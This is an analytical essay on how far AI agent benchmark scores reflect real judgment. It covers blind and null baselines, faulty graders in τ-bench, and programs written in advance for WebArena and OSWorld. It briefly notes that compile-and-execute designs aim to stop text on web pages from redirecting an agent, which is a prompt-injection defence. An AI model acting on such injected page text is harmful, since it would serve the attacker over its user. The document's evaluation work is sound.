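Language researchers tested for the same problem by hiding part of the question. In natural language inference, a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. To build SNLI, a dataset with hundreds of thousands of such pairs, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind.

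The workers developed habits for writing hypotheses quickly. Given a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, they could write a contradiction by adding "not", or something that might be true by inventing a purpose, such as supporting her family. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier to label hypotheses without their premises. It labelled 67% of SNLI correctly, compared with 34% for always giving the most common label. On MultiNLI, which draws on more varied writing, it got about 53%, compared with 35%.

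Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues ran a similar test on ten datasets at about the same time (*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, 2018). On six of them, their classifier clearly did better than always guessing the most common label. On one of those six, it scored 87%, above the best published result of 81%.

Gururangan and colleagues also split each test set into the examples their classifier got right (the easy part) and those it got wrong (the hard part). The strongest of three models that read both sentences scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. The easy part was 67% of the test set, so the blind classifier matched $0.67 \times 0.934 / 0.865$, or about 72%, of the model's successes. But a system that read hypotheses in the same way as the classifier would score far below 72.7% on the hard part, so the model clearly used the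 premise too. A large blind share therefore makes the total score weak evidence of the skill, but doesn't show that the skill is missing.

In response, Gururangan and colleagues released the hard examples as separate test sets, and Poliak and colleagues asked the creators of new datasets to report a hypothesis-only score. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) proposed a training method that reduces a model's reliance on such clues without extra data.

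Deleting the easy examples turned out to be a poor solution. Removing every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word mostly in the other two classes, so it becomes a clue that an example is not a contradiction. Agent benchmarks could have the same problem. Removing every τ-bench task that an empty answer passes would remove most of the requests that an agent should refuse, and an agent that agreed to everything would then score well.

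In the Room-to-Room benchmark, an agent follows written directions through photographs of real homes. In *Shifting the Baseline*, Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018) trained a version of the agent with every image replaced by zeros. It still had the directions, its own previous action and a signal showing which moves were possible, for example whether a wall blocked the way. In unfamiliar houses, this blind agent reached the target 22.1% of the time, compared with 19.6% for the full agent.

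That result depended on how the agents were trained. In the first experiment, they saw only the correct route during training, whatever action they predicted. When Thomason and colleagues instead let the agents follow their own choices in training, and so see more of each house, the full agent scored 21.8% and the blind one 13.9%. So a blind baseline can win because the sighted system has learned badly, even on a task where sight helps.

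The same paper also covers IQUAD, a set of questions about simulated rooms, which its creators randomised so that the question alone would reveal little about the answer. A model that saw only the question scored 41.7%, the same as always giving the most common answer, while the full model scored 88.3%. On EQA, a similar dataset without that safeguard, the question-only model scored 48.8% and the full model 64.0%. Half of EQA's questions about the colour of a bathtub, for instance, had the answer "grey". Thomason and colleagues recommended that researchers test their systems without vision and, separately, without language, since many earlier papers had removed only one.

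### An agent that does nothing

The blind baseline for a language-model agent can be simpler than any of these. On τ-bench, Zhu and colleagues' null agent returned only empty answers. It passed 19 of the 50 airline tasks because an empty answer, like a correct refusal, leaves the database unchanged.

Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that returns all the data in its reply. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, compared with 38% and 6% for the null agent. The extra passes come from questions where nothing in the database should change but the reply must contain specific text, which is included when the agent returns all the data.

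Real agents have often scored lower than the null agent. *TAU-bench Airline*, a leaderboard from Princeton, lists 26 results for models released in 2025. The best is 56%, and 13 are below the null agent's 38%. Those 13 agents aren't less capable than the null agent, because the totals count successes on different tasks. The null agent fails every task that requires a change, whereas a real agent may complete some of those but fail others by cancelling a ticket that it should have left alone.

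For the same reason, the totals are of little use for judging the top agents. An agent that scores 56% has solved 28 tasks. The null agent could also pass anywhere from 0 to 19 of those, or 0% to 68%.

The null agent's 38% pass rate on the airline tasks shows that the grader scores no response the same as a considered refusal. Those tasks may still need judgment, because refusing a refund correctly requires checking the booking and the customer's reason against the policy, and the null agent checked neither. Testing whether the refusal needs a model's judgment requires writing a branching program that checks the booking and seeing whether it refuses the right customers.

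A study that counts scriptable tasks should report the null agent's passes separately. Any script that leaves the database unchanged will pass those tasks, even one that refuses every customer, so passing them doesn't show whether the script's rules were any good.

### Three reasons why a blind system passes

The cases so far have different causes, and they need different remedies.

| Reason | What happens | Example | Remedy |
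|---|---|---|---|
| Scriptable skill | The intended task follows a routine | Steady walking on flat ground | None needed, but the score shouldn't count as evidence of runtime judgment |
| Unintended shortcut | A correct result is reachable without the intended skill | Guessing a label from the hypothesis | Change the tasks or the environment |
| Faulty grader | The grader accepts a wrong or missing result | An empty reply to a refund request | Change the grader |

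Zhu and colleagues base their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of checks for people who build or use agent benchmarks, on a related distinction between task validity and outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the capability the task is meant to measure, so a shortcut violates it. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent has solved the task, which isn't the case when the grader is faulty.

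A benchmark can test a scriptable skill and still meet both conditions. One designed to test whether an agent can process a routine return still measures that, even if a ten-line program can also do it. Readers go wrong when they take the score as evidence of another ability, such as coping with the unexpected.

Zhu and colleagues classify the null agent's success under both conditions. In their introduction, they present it as a failure of task validity, because an agent can pass without knowing the ticketing rules. In their detailed findings, they list it among the failures of the outcome checks, because the expected result is trivial. The right classification depends on how the task is defined. If the task is to leave the database in the right state, the null agent completes it without having the capability being tested. But if the task is to serve the customer correctly, the null agent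 fails and the grader passes it by mistake. The second definition seems to me a better description of customer service, and it identifies the outcome check as the part that needs repair.

The checklist's third part, on reporting, includes an item for publishing the scores of trivial agents. Zhu and colleagues applied the whole checklist to ten well-known benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven, outcome validity in seven, and reporting in all ten. WebArena, for example, had no published score for a trivial agent, although an agent that does nothing passes 4.4% of its tasks. GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, got credit for having a published score for a plain search engine.

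### What later versions of τ-bench repaired

Several groups have since corrected τ-bench. *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a newer page from the Princeton group, reports that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known faults. The group now also scores agents on the other 26. The agent that ranks first in *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* is 83.1% accurate on that subset, far above any agent on the older leaderboard.

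Sierra, which maintains the benchmark, released τ³-bench in March 2026 with corrections from outside contributors. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, counted changes to 29 of the 50 airline tasks. The ones Cao examined closely had new customer instructions or new expected actions, while the airline's policy stayed the same. Two of them depend on whether a customer with a basic economy ticket may upgrade the cabin to change the flight. The policy doesn't settle this, and one revised task allows the workaround while the other refuses it.

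These repairs mostly help agents that the grader had wrongly failed. *τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists wrong answer keys, answers that contradict the policy, unclear requests, and dates that have already passed as reasons for dropping tasks. It doesn't list passing an empty answer as a reason. One likely reason for the omission is that people look for faults in failed runs. In a procedure from *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), for example, a model reads the transcript of a failed run and classifies the failure as the agent's fault or the benchmark's. A review of failed runs can't find tasks that pass agents too easily. The 26-task subset could contain anywhere from none to all of the 19 tasks that the null agent originally passed.

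The null agent's score was still high in late 2026. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested the graders of 146 airline and banking tasks, which they group under the name τ²-bench. In 24 of the airline tasks, the reference solution leaves the database unchanged. One of these also requires information in the reply, but an agent that does nothing gets full marks on the other 23, which is 46% of a 50-task set. The banking tasks first appeared with τ³-bench, so the airline tasks may well have been the corrected versions.

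Total scores are more informative than they were in 2025 because current agents score higher. According to Sierra, text agents that reason before replying score about 85%. If an agent scored 85% on airline tasks, 46% of which the null agent passes, the two would have between 31 and 46 successes in common per 100 tasks. The null agent would therefore also pass between 36% and 54% of the tasks the agent passed.

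The null agent passed none of the banking tasks, because each requires a change to the database. It also failed all 72 tasks that Zhang and colleagues could use from Terminal-Bench and TB-Science, two benchmarks of command-line work in which the grader runs tests on the files the agent leaves behind. The null agent is a very weak baseline, though, because its failure on a task shows only that the task requires some action. A fixed list of commands might still be enough to pass.

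### Searching instead of browsing

WebVoyager is a benchmark of tasks on 15 live websites. By early 2025, developers were reporting success rates close to 90% on it. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) suspected that the tasks were too easy and built a two-step agent to test this. The agent writes a Google query, then opens one of the results and checks whether the answer is there. It does nothing else on the website, such as filling in forms, setting filters or following further links.

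Xue and colleagues ran it on 100 tasks sampled across the websites and judged the results by hand. It solved 51, so given the sample size, the true rate is probably between 41% and 61%.

Unlike the null agent, the search agent actually finds the answers, so the grader isn't at fault. It also reads the page it opens, so it isn't blind. It is close to a program with model calls, because its two steps are fixed and a model only has to supply the query and interpret the page. But it avoids navigating a website, which is the skill the benchmark was meant to test. Xue and colleagues attribute the shortcut partly to how WebVoyager's tasks were written. Some came from an older dataset, Mind2Web, and a language model generated more in the same style. Many of the resulting tasks need little navigation.

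If an agent solves 90% of the tasks and the search agent solves 51%, they have between 41 and 51 successes in common per 100 tasks, so the search agent could match between 46% and 57% of the other agent's successes. The stronger agent would still have solved at least 39 of the 49 tasks that the search agent failed, or about 80%. By this calculation, the shortcut inflated the score but doesn't account for most of the gap between the two agents. However, the 90% figures came largely from automatic grading, and Xue and colleagues found that WebVoyager's automatic grader often disagreed with people, so the real scores were probably lower.

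Their replacement, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 websites. They began with 650 human-written tasks from Mind2Web and found that 47% no longer worked or had outdated solutions. They kept 167 tasks that were as different from one another as possible, rewrote 24 others, took 34 from a related benchmark and wrote 75 new ones for popular websites. They removed ambiguous requests and sites that block automated visitors, and promised that when a task stops working, they will replace it with one of similar difficulty.

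The search agent solved 22% of a 100-task sample from the new benchmark. Its success depended heavily on how many steps a person needs to complete a task.

| Steps a person needs | Tasks in the benchmark | Search agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 83 | Nearly 50% |
| 6 to 10 | 143 | 18% |
| 11 or more | 74 | 3% |

So the shortcut is rarer, but on short tasks it still works about as often as it did on WebVoyager. For their main comparison, Xue and colleagues also blocked the shortcut by starting each agent on the relevant website and telling it not to use Google. OpenAI's Operator scored highest of the six agents they tested, at 61%, and most of the others did no better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so these scores are more useful for showing how inflated the earlier scores were than for judging what agents can do now.

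Comparing the two benchmarks doesn't isolate the effect of the shortcut, because the new tasks are also longer, cover more websites and had human graders. A low score for the search agent also doesn't rule out that a program written in advance could do the tasks. A single search can't complete a task that needs eleven clicks, but those clicks might be the same every time.

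## How many website tasks could a program written in advance complete?

Even a task that takes eleven clicks may take the same ones every time, in which case a program written in advance could complete it. To count such tasks, researchers can judge whether each one could be programmed this way, or they can write the programs and run them. A group at Berkeley has done both on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks. It includes working copies of an online shop, the shop's administration pages, a discussion forum, the code-hosting site GitLab, a map, and reference sites such as Wikipedia.

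### Compile first, execute later

Piet and colleagues call their design compile-and-execute. A model acts as a compiler, writing the whole program before it sees anything from the live site. The design is meant to improve security, since text on a web page can't redirect a program whose steps are already fixed. Other groups have applied the same idea to desktop software and, in a system called CaMeL, to agents that call typed tools.

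Nobody can write such a program using only clicks, because a click on the same spot might open a product, place an order or delete an item, depending on the page. The compiler needs operations with a stable meaning, such as "search products" or "post a comment", each with declared input and output types. A collection of these operations is called a typed interface.

The six annotators sorted the WebArena tasks into three classes, assuming that every site had a complete interface of this kind. "Safe" tasks need only a static program. "Safe with influence" tasks need a program that calls a model, so text on the site can influence the result but not the steps. "Replan-needed" tasks have steps that depend on instructions found during the task, and the annotators gave no WebArena task that label.

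| Site | Tasks | Static program | Program with model calls | Example needing model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 192 | 154 (80%) | 38 (20%) | Find the cheapest dock with at least 11 slots |
| Shop administration | 184 | 151 (82%) | 33 (18%) | Delete the negative reviews |
| Forum | 129 | 106 (82%) | 23 (18%) | Find posts that recommend a single book |
| GitLab | 204 | 185 (91%) | 19 (9%) | Clone the best repository on a topic |
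| Map | 128 | 101 (79%) | 27 (21%) | Locate the city with the Liberty Bell |
| Wikipedia | 23 | 2 (9%) | 21 (91%) | Find a person's birthplace |
| Total | 860 | 699 (81%) | 161 (19%) | |

Adding the best-rated noise-cancelling headphones under $200 to a shopping cart is a typical "safe" task because a program written in advance can search, remove everything over $200, sort by rating and add the top result. Choosing a dock by its number of slots is harder because sellers describe the slots in free text and in different formats, so the program needs a model to read each listing.

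The map example, by contrast, requires knowing which city has the Liberty Bell, and that knowledge doesn't come from the website. A language model writing the program can put "Philadelphia" in the code before it runs. The 19% therefore includes some tasks that require general knowledge to write the program but no judgment while it runs.

### Why 812 tasks became 860

Piet and colleagues count 860 tasks, 48 more than WebArena contains, probably because they counted the tasks that span several sites twice. *Environment Maps* (Feng, Sharma and Maamari, 2026) lists 187 tasks that use only the shop, 182 that use only its administration pages, 180 for GitLab, 109 for the map and 106 for the forum. These add up to 764, and another 48 tasks span several sites, which makes 812.

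The site totals in the annotation exceed these single-site counts by 96, twice the number of tasks that span two sites (48), so the annotators almost certainly counted each of those tasks once under each site. In one of them, the agent must create a GitLab repository from a filmography on Wikipedia. All 23 Wikipedia tasks must span two sites, because no WebArena task uses Wikipedia alone.

The double counting barely changes the result. If each of the 48 tasks got the same label both times, at least 21 of them need model calls, because 21 of the Wikipedia tasks do. Counting every task once then puts the static share between 83% and 86%.

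### What the annotators could have missed

The larger doubt is that nobody ran such a program, and the annotation appears in a position paper that argues for them. Piet and colleagues describe two cases in which a program would fail. In one, a user asks for a project called "COVID location tracker", but the project's description omits the word "tracker", so the search finds nothing. An agent would see the empty result and try a shorter query. In the other, a user types "furnture", and the program might search for the misspelled word and report that the shop has no furniture. A programmer can add retries, but only for problems they anticipate. The finding that no task needs replanning therefore depends on both a search function that finds what the user meant and an interface that covers everything the site can do.

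Existing interfaces cover much less. The forum's interface has 16 operations and supports only a third of the forum's tasks. GitLab's has hundreds of operations, but users still have to get an RSS feed token from the web page.

### Running the programs

In November 2026, the same group published a test of the idea, *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). They built the missing interfaces by hand for four of the sites. They collected the native operations, documented their quirks, and wrote browser automation for whatever the native interface left out, such as voting on the forum. Their system, Baya, then gave each task to a coding agent, which wrote a Python program and tested it against simulated responses before the program ran on the live site.

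Baya's programs completed an average of 77.8% of 581 tasks across three models, and 81.9% with the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. An ordinary agent loop averaged 66.7%, even though it had the same operations and documentation and could also use the browser.

| Site | Tasks | Baya's programs (Sonnet 4.6) | Agent loop with the same interface (Sonnet 4.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 154 | 92.9% | 77.3% |
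| Shop | 171 | 71.3% | 50.3% |
| Shop administration | 150 | 81.3% | 64.7% |
| Forum | 106 | 84.0% | 38.7% |
| All | 581 | 81.9% | 59.0% |

The 581 tasks exclude tasks on the map site, tasks that span several sites, and 42 tasks that the researchers judged ambiguous or impossible. If all the excluded tasks count as failures, the Sonnet programs completed 476 of WebArena's 812 tasks, or 59%. This is a pessimistic minimum for the whole benchmark, because the researchers didn't score Baya on the excluded tasks.

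Of the 627 programs the researchers analysed, only 11 (1.8%) called a model at runtime. The annotators had expected model calls in about 16% of the tasks on these four sites. Many programs instead used a function that compares strings for similarity, which sometimes isn't enough. Chow and colleagues give the example of finding reviewers who complain that a pair of headphones has small ear cups, since a reviewer can say so without using the word "small". Some of the programs that failed may well have needed a model, but nearly all of those that passed called none, so the tasks they completed needed no runtime judgment.

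Baya's scores include programs that were revised after an earlier version failed, so some were not strictly written in advance. When a program reported an error, the coding agent received the error message and could revise the program, up to three times. The messages contained no content from the site. One error, for instance, was that a search didn't accept a filter called "category", which the agent would have known beforehand with better documentation.

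An earlier version of Baya wrote a structured plan instead of Python, using a limited set of operations for filtering, looping and branching. With Sonnet 4.6, this version averaged 66.9% across the four sites, compared with 82.4% for the Python version. The difference was largest on the shop and its administration pages, where programs have to work through many pages of results and combine records from several calls.

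With Sonnet 4.6, Baya's programs completed 81.9% of the tasks and the agent loop completed 59.0%, which implies that the programs completed at least 69% of the tasks the loop solved.

The comparison doesn't show that deciding in advance is better than deciding along the way. Baya used more money and time per task, at $0.70 and 327 seconds compared with $0.34 and 87 seconds for the agent loop, which was also limited to 30 actions. On the administration pages, two of the three models did better in the agent loop. Web pages sometimes offer a shortcut that the interface lacks. For example, a "Reorder" button on the shop's website does in one click what takes a program half a dozen calls. *cotomi Act* (2026) also describes a much better agent that works step by step and completes 75.7% of the full benchmark. On the 179 tasks that people also attempted, it scored 80.4%, compared with 78.2% for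 people.

### One script for several tasks

Baya's coding agent wrote a new program for each task, but a programmer who knew the benchmark could manage with far fewer. Annotators for *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) wrote each request as a template with blanks, then filled in the blanks in several ways. The 812 tasks come from 241 templates, an average of 3.4 tasks per template.

One program can complete every task from a template for finding the most recent order with a given status. It takes the status as its only input, such as cancelled, pending or completed, then filters the orders, sorts them by date and returns the most recent. But in a template for creating an account on one site identical to the user's account on another, the site names vary, so each task may involve a different form. Zhou and colleagues warn that tasks from the same template can require different actions.

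A system that fails one task often fails the others from the same template for the same reason, so the benchmark provides less evidence than 812 independent tasks would. A margin of error calculated as if the tasks were independent will be too narrow.

An early agent, *SteP*, showed how much it helps to know the types of task in advance. Sodhi, Branavan and colleagues (2023) grouped similar WebArena requests and wrote 14 "policies" to cover them. Each policy was a prompt rather than a script, with instructions and examples for one kind of job, such as searching a list. GPT-4 Turbo still chose every action. A policy could also call another policy to do part of its job.

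SteP scored 33.5%, compared with 14.9% for the best earlier agent based on GPT-4. On the forum, the score rose from 11% to 59%. When Sodhi and colleagues put the instructions from all the policies into one long prompt, the agent scored 23%, so part of the gain came from the instructions and part from dividing them into separate policies.

*AI Agents That Matter* (2024) used SteP as a case study when it led WebArena's leaderboard with 35.8%, over ten points ahead of the next agent. SteP's policy for reaching a user's profile on the forum was to add "/user/" and the user's name to the site's address. That stops working if the site changes its addresses, and it doesn't help on a different site. WebArena had no held-out tasks that would have exposed this weakness. The paper mostly criticized the benchmark and accepted that the design made sense for SteP's developers, who wanted to build policies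 for tasks known in advance. But someone choosing an agent for other websites would have learned little from SteP's rank.

Agents have long since outscored SteP, but a WebArena score can still reflect, as SteP's did, what the developer knew about the benchmark's tasks. Readers can tell how much only from a description of how the developer prepared the system.

### Learning the site before the task

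*ActionEngine* (Zhong, Faisal and colleagues, 2026), from Georgia Tech and Microsoft, replaces the hand-built interface with one that a model discovers. A crawling agent first explores the website and maps its types of page, what a user can do on each, and where each action leads. Two forum pages with different posts count as the same type, so the map's size depends on the site's design, not on how much content it holds. GitLab's map has 219 types of page and over a thousand operations. A crawl took between 36 minutes and about four hours per site and cost $12 to $37.

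To do a task, a model reads the relevant part of the map and writes a short program using these operations. Ordinary code then adds any missing navigation steps by searching the map for a route from one page to the next, and turns each operation into browser commands. The program can call a model while it runs to interpret what it finds.

Before the evaluation, the system also attempted one practice task for each WebArena template, and a repair agent corrected the map whenever something failed. The practice tasks had different details from the evaluation tasks, and the repair agent wasn't allowed to store solutions. During the evaluation, Zhong and colleagues switched the repair agent off, so each program ran once as written.

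| Site | Tasks | Programs, after the crawl | Programs, after the warm-up | Claude Code, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | 106 | 89.0% | 95.0% | 92.4% |
| Shop | 187 | 80.7% | 87.0% | 79.7% |
| Shop administration | 182 | 74.0% | 95.3% | 74.2% |
| GitLab | 180 | 55.0% | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| All | 655 | 73.1% | 91.2% | 82.7% |

All three columns used the same model, Claude Opus 4.6. After the warm-up, the programs cost $0.05 per task and Claude Code cost $0.40, so the savings covered the cost of the crawl after 39 to 101 tasks, depending on the site.

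The programs completed 91.2% of the tasks, and Claude Code completed 82.7%. Even if Claude Code solved every task the programs failed, the programs must have completed at least 89% of the tasks it solved. So if the programs' author knows the site this well, at most about one in nine of Claude Code's successes can have depended on choosing actions during the task.

The warm-up gave the author information about similar tasks as well as about the site, so the 73.1% from only the crawl is a better estimate of what knowledge of the site alone makes possible. Both figures may be slightly too high, because Zhong and colleagues reviewed every system's failed runs by hand and accepted correct answers that the grader had rejected, but didn't review the passes.

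### Scripts written after looking

Some systems write their script only after seeing the page. In *Agentic Compilation* (2026), Chundru, of the automation company Selfotix, gives a model the request and a simplified copy of the web page. The model replies once with a list of browser actions, which can include loops. A person checks the list, and ordinary software then runs it as often as needed without calling a model again.

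Chundru had a model write workflows for three kinds of website task. It produced a usable workflow in 46 of 50 attempts for extracting business listings, 8 of 10 for filling in forms, and 47 of 50 for identifying the software behind a website. Those workflows gave the right result in 95% to 98% of runs. Writing each one cost between $0.002 and $0.092. Chundru estimates that extracting 500 profiles with an agent that consults a model at every step would cost about $150.

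The results show that a single look at a page is often enough to automate a stable routine. They don't show how many web tasks are stable routines, because these jobs were repetitive by design and Chundru deliberately didn't use WebArena.

Microsoft's *Webwright* (Lu, Xu and colleagues) takes this approach further by giving a model a terminal and letting it write small programs that open a browser, explore the website and take screenshots. The model revises its code as it learns. Before finishing, it must run a final script from a clean start and check the result.

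Xue and colleagues built Online-Mind2Web, a 300-task benchmark, to replace WebVoyager. Webwright with GPT-5.4 completed 86.7% of the tasks, according to the benchmark's automatic grader, and averaged 26 steps and $2.37 per task. On Odysseys, a set of 200 long tasks that span several websites, it scored 60.1%, compared with 33.5% for GPT-5.4 without Webwright.

The agent makes new plans throughout, and the script exists only once the agent has worked out how to do the task, so the 86.7% is not the share of tasks that a program written in advance could complete. The script's author knows nearly as much as someone who has seen the answer. The scripts do offer a way to avoid repeating that work. Lu and colleagues turned them into tools with adjustable inputs, which a much smaller model could then choose from and run.

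### Missing interfaces, site knowledge or judgment

On the four sites where Baya ran, the annotators thought static programs could complete 84% of the tasks. Baya's programs completed 73% to 82%, depending on the model that wrote them. Part of this small gap reflects the models' skill at writing programs, since all three had the same interface.

The gap would be far larger without the hand-built interfaces. The forum's native interface supports a third of its tasks. After Chow and colleagues added the missing operations, programs from each of the three models completed at least 83% of the 106 forum tasks in the evaluation, although the requests and the need for judgment had not changed.

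Knowledge of the site accounts for much of the rest. ActionEngine's warm-up added 18 percentage points, mostly by correcting how the system located buttons, how long it waited for a page to update, and how it described operations to the model that wrote the programs. Step-by-step agents lack this knowledge too. When Feng and colleagues gave such an agent recordings of people using the sites and a structured map made from them, its success rate rose from 14.2% to 28.2%. An agent that explores a website during a task may therefore spend much of its effort learning facts that could have been written down for it in advance.

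Few of the tasks that ActionEngine failed clearly needed new decisions at runtime. It failed about 58 of its 655 tasks after the warm-up. In about 23 of those, the request was ambiguous and the program interpreted it differently from the grader. For example, a user asked it to downvote the top two posts "ever in history", which the program took to mean the whole site, though the site has a forum called "history". Looking at the site might have helped there, but often the request had two reasonable meanings.

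About 22 failures, or 3% of all tasks, came from searches. One program searched GitLab for issues about the "OPT model" and found none, because their titles used terms such as "OPT-175B". An agent could read the empty result and try other words. A program could also find the issues by listing all of them and asking a model which were relevant, if the list was short enough. On a site with millions of items, the list would be too long, and the system would have to choose its next search after seeing the results of the last one.

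Few WebArena tasks require such choices. Piet and colleagues prefer an agent loop for websites that change often, tasks that require exploration before anyone can write a plan, and work that spans many sites. WebArena's sites are fixed copies that reset to the same state, and only 48 of its tasks involve more than one site. The share of everyday web tasks that a program written in advance could complete may therefore be well below 81%.

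## How much desktop work can be planned before seeing the screen?

Websites make it easier to write the program first, because a developer can replace the pages with typed operations such as "search products". Many desktop programs have no such interface, so a script has to click buttons, and its author can't know where they will be until the screen appears.

OSWorld, the best-known benchmark for desktop work, has 369 tasks on an Ubuntu Linux machine with programs such as the Chrome browser, the office suite LibreOffice and the image editor GIMP. Its grader checks the machine's final state. The request is often a single sentence with no information about which programs are open.

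In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (January 2026, since revised), Foerster and colleagues tested whether a model could still write the whole program in advance, which they call single-shot planning. A planner model receives the request and a list of functions, and never sees the screen, even while its program runs. The program can call a separate perception model to look at the screen and find a button or check a condition, but that model can't add steps. Like compile-and-execute on the web, the design is a security measure.

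### Observe, verify, act

One OSWorld task asks the agent to browse "the natural products database". The browser already shows the website drugs.com, which the planner has no way of knowing. Foerster and colleagues' method, CaMeL-NOVA, tells the planner to build its program out of steps that observe, verify and act. In simplified form, a plan for this task begins like this:

```
summary = describe the screen
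if summary fits "a website is open":
    for each way of describing the site's search box:
        spot = find(description)
        if spot exists: click it, type the query, stop looking
elif summary fits "only the desktop is showing":
    open the browser and search the web
else:
    ...
```

To observe, the program gets a short description of the screen from the perception model. To verify, it has a model compare that description with a guess the planner wrote beforehand. The result, OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN, determines which branch runs. To act, the program sends a description of the target element to the perception model, which returns the coordinates, and the program clicks there. Ordinary code then compares the screen before and after the click. If nothing changed, the program tries another description or searches the text of the page's elements.

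On drugs.com, the natural products database is under a list of drug categories. Someone looking at the site could navigate to it, but a planner that can't see the site has to rely on prior knowledge of natural products. A plan by Gemini 3 Pro soon leaves the site to look for scientific databases such as COCONUT. A plan by GPT-5 tries the site's own search first and uses those databases only as a last resort.

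Planners often left websites too early, so Foerster and colleagues added advice against it to the planner's prompt, along with routines for cookie pop-ups, menus and scrolling. Plans completed 35 of 60 tasks within three attempts with CaMeL-NOVA, compared with 11 with a generic prompt and no function for verifying guesses. The researchers developed this advice while trying to make plans succeed on OSWorld, so the planner had more information than the request and the interface documentation.

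### What the 57% and the 19% are percentages of

Foerster and colleagues report that single-shot planning retains up to 57% of frontier models' performance and improves small models by up to 19%. The two percentages have different baselines.

The 57% figure comes from tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Working as an ordinary agent, with one attempt per task and at most 15 steps, it solved 109 of the 339 tasks that Foerster and colleagues could grade automatically. They then gave those 109 tasks to a planner, with Claude as the perception model. Within five attempts, the plans completed 62 of them, so 57% of Claude's successes were scriptable, counting programs that call a model as scripts. The researchers repeated the test with two smaller open models.

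| Agent | Tasks it solved alone | Completed with one plan | Within three plans | Within five plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 | 42% | 58% | 65% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 76 | 29% | 49% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 28% | 52% | 57% |

The planner wrote each plan from scratch, without knowing how earlier ones had failed, and a task counted as completed if any of the plans passed. The share for Claude rises from 28% with one plan per task to about 73% with twenty.

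The 57% figure, which allows several attempts, is reasonable for judging whether a task can be scripted at all, because one working program shows that it can, unless it passed by luck. The 28% is more useful to a user who wants to know how much performance they would keep, since a real desktop doesn't reset after a failed plan and no grader picks out the plan that worked.

The baseline is also low, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 scoring 37.7% in this test, compared with a published 58.1% when it had 50 steps. The tasks it can solve only with more steps are probably longer and harder to plan, so plans may retain a smaller share of its full performance than was measured here.

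The 19% comes from running UI-TARS on the whole benchmark. It scored 24.4% as an ordinary agent and 29.0% as the perception model for a planner, a gain of 4.6 percentage points, or 19% of the original score. Both scores include 30 tasks that every system passes by default. On the other 339, the number of tasks completed rose from 60 to 77. But this again compares three plans per task with one attempt by the agent. With one plan per task, the planner setup completed 51, fewer than the agent's 60. The planner was also a much stronger model than UI-TARS and could supply knowledge that UI-TARS lacked.

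The "half" figure covers only desktop tasks that an agent had already solved. Of all 339 tasks, the plans with UI-TARS completed 15% with one attempt and 23% within three. Only the planner works without seeing the screen. The perception model reads the screen throughout the task, and about 60% of the branches in an average plan depend on a model's output.

The perception models were also trained as agents that choose actions, and they sometimes chose one when asked only to find an element. A model might skip ahead and return the location for a different action. Foerster and colleagues added a check that rejects an answer when the model's stated reasoning doesn't match the query.

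Even so, success depended much more on the planner than on the perception model. On the 60 tasks that UI-TARS had solved alone, the plans completed 39, 40 or 41 within five attempts, depending on which of three perception models they used. On 17 of these tasks, nine planners each completed between 4 and 12. GPT-5 did best, but it completed only 3 with its first plan and needed five attempts to reach 12.

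### The price of foresight

A planner that can't see the screen has to prepare for everything that might appear on it. Foerster and colleagues compared their OSWorld plans with plans for AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle email, banking and travel through typed tools.

| Average per plan | OSWorld | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 213 | 52 |
| Tool calls | 41 | 5 |
| Branches | 40 | 4 |
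| Branches that depend on a model's output | 24 | 2 |

The OSWorld plans have almost one branch for every tool call. Many of these branches cover situations that don't arise in a given run. A run that starts on a website, for example, doesn't need the instructions for opening a browser. An agent that looked at the screen first wouldn't have to write those instructions.

The plans stay short because most branches rejoin. Once a cookie pop-up is gone, for example, the next step is the same however it was closed. If each branch led to a separate continuation, forty independent yes-or-no branches could produce about a trillion paths. The planner does have to write a separate continuation for each possibility when an early discovery changes everything that follows.

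Planning ahead also takes more computation. On the 17 tasks, the models in the single-shot system wrote about 35 times as much text as an ordinary agent, mostly in the plans. The system used 1.9 times as many tokens (the units in which models process text) when both reading and writing are counted.

Foerster and colleagues also tested a design based on Microsoft's Fides, in which the planner chooses one action at a time but receives only yes-or-no results about the screen's contents. This design used 30 times as many tokens as the ordinary agent. It completed 20 of the 60 UI-TARS tasks on the first attempt, compared with 25 for single-shot plans, and both completed the same number after five attempts. Choosing actions at runtime therefore did not improve results when the planner received so little information between actions.

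Additional attempts helped partly because the plans differed so much. Two plans for the same OSWorld task shared only about 4% of their possible paths, compared with 39% on AgentDojo. Planners that wrote nearly the same plan each time gained little from further attempts. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, went from 5 of the 17 tasks with one plan to 6 with five.

Foerster and colleagues conclude that current benchmarks depend less on reacting in real time than people had thought. Their results support this conclusion for the tasks their plans completed. Where a plan failed, the task may have needed replanning, the perception model may have misread the screen, or the planner may have left out a branch.

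### Using a terminal instead of clicking

Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed OSWorld task by task and found that about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, where the user types commands. In another 30%, terminal commands and Python scripts can replace much of the clicking. The review measured how far commands and scripts can replace clicking, not whether an agent could write them before seeing the screen, so the combined 45% is not the share of tasks that can be scripted in advance.

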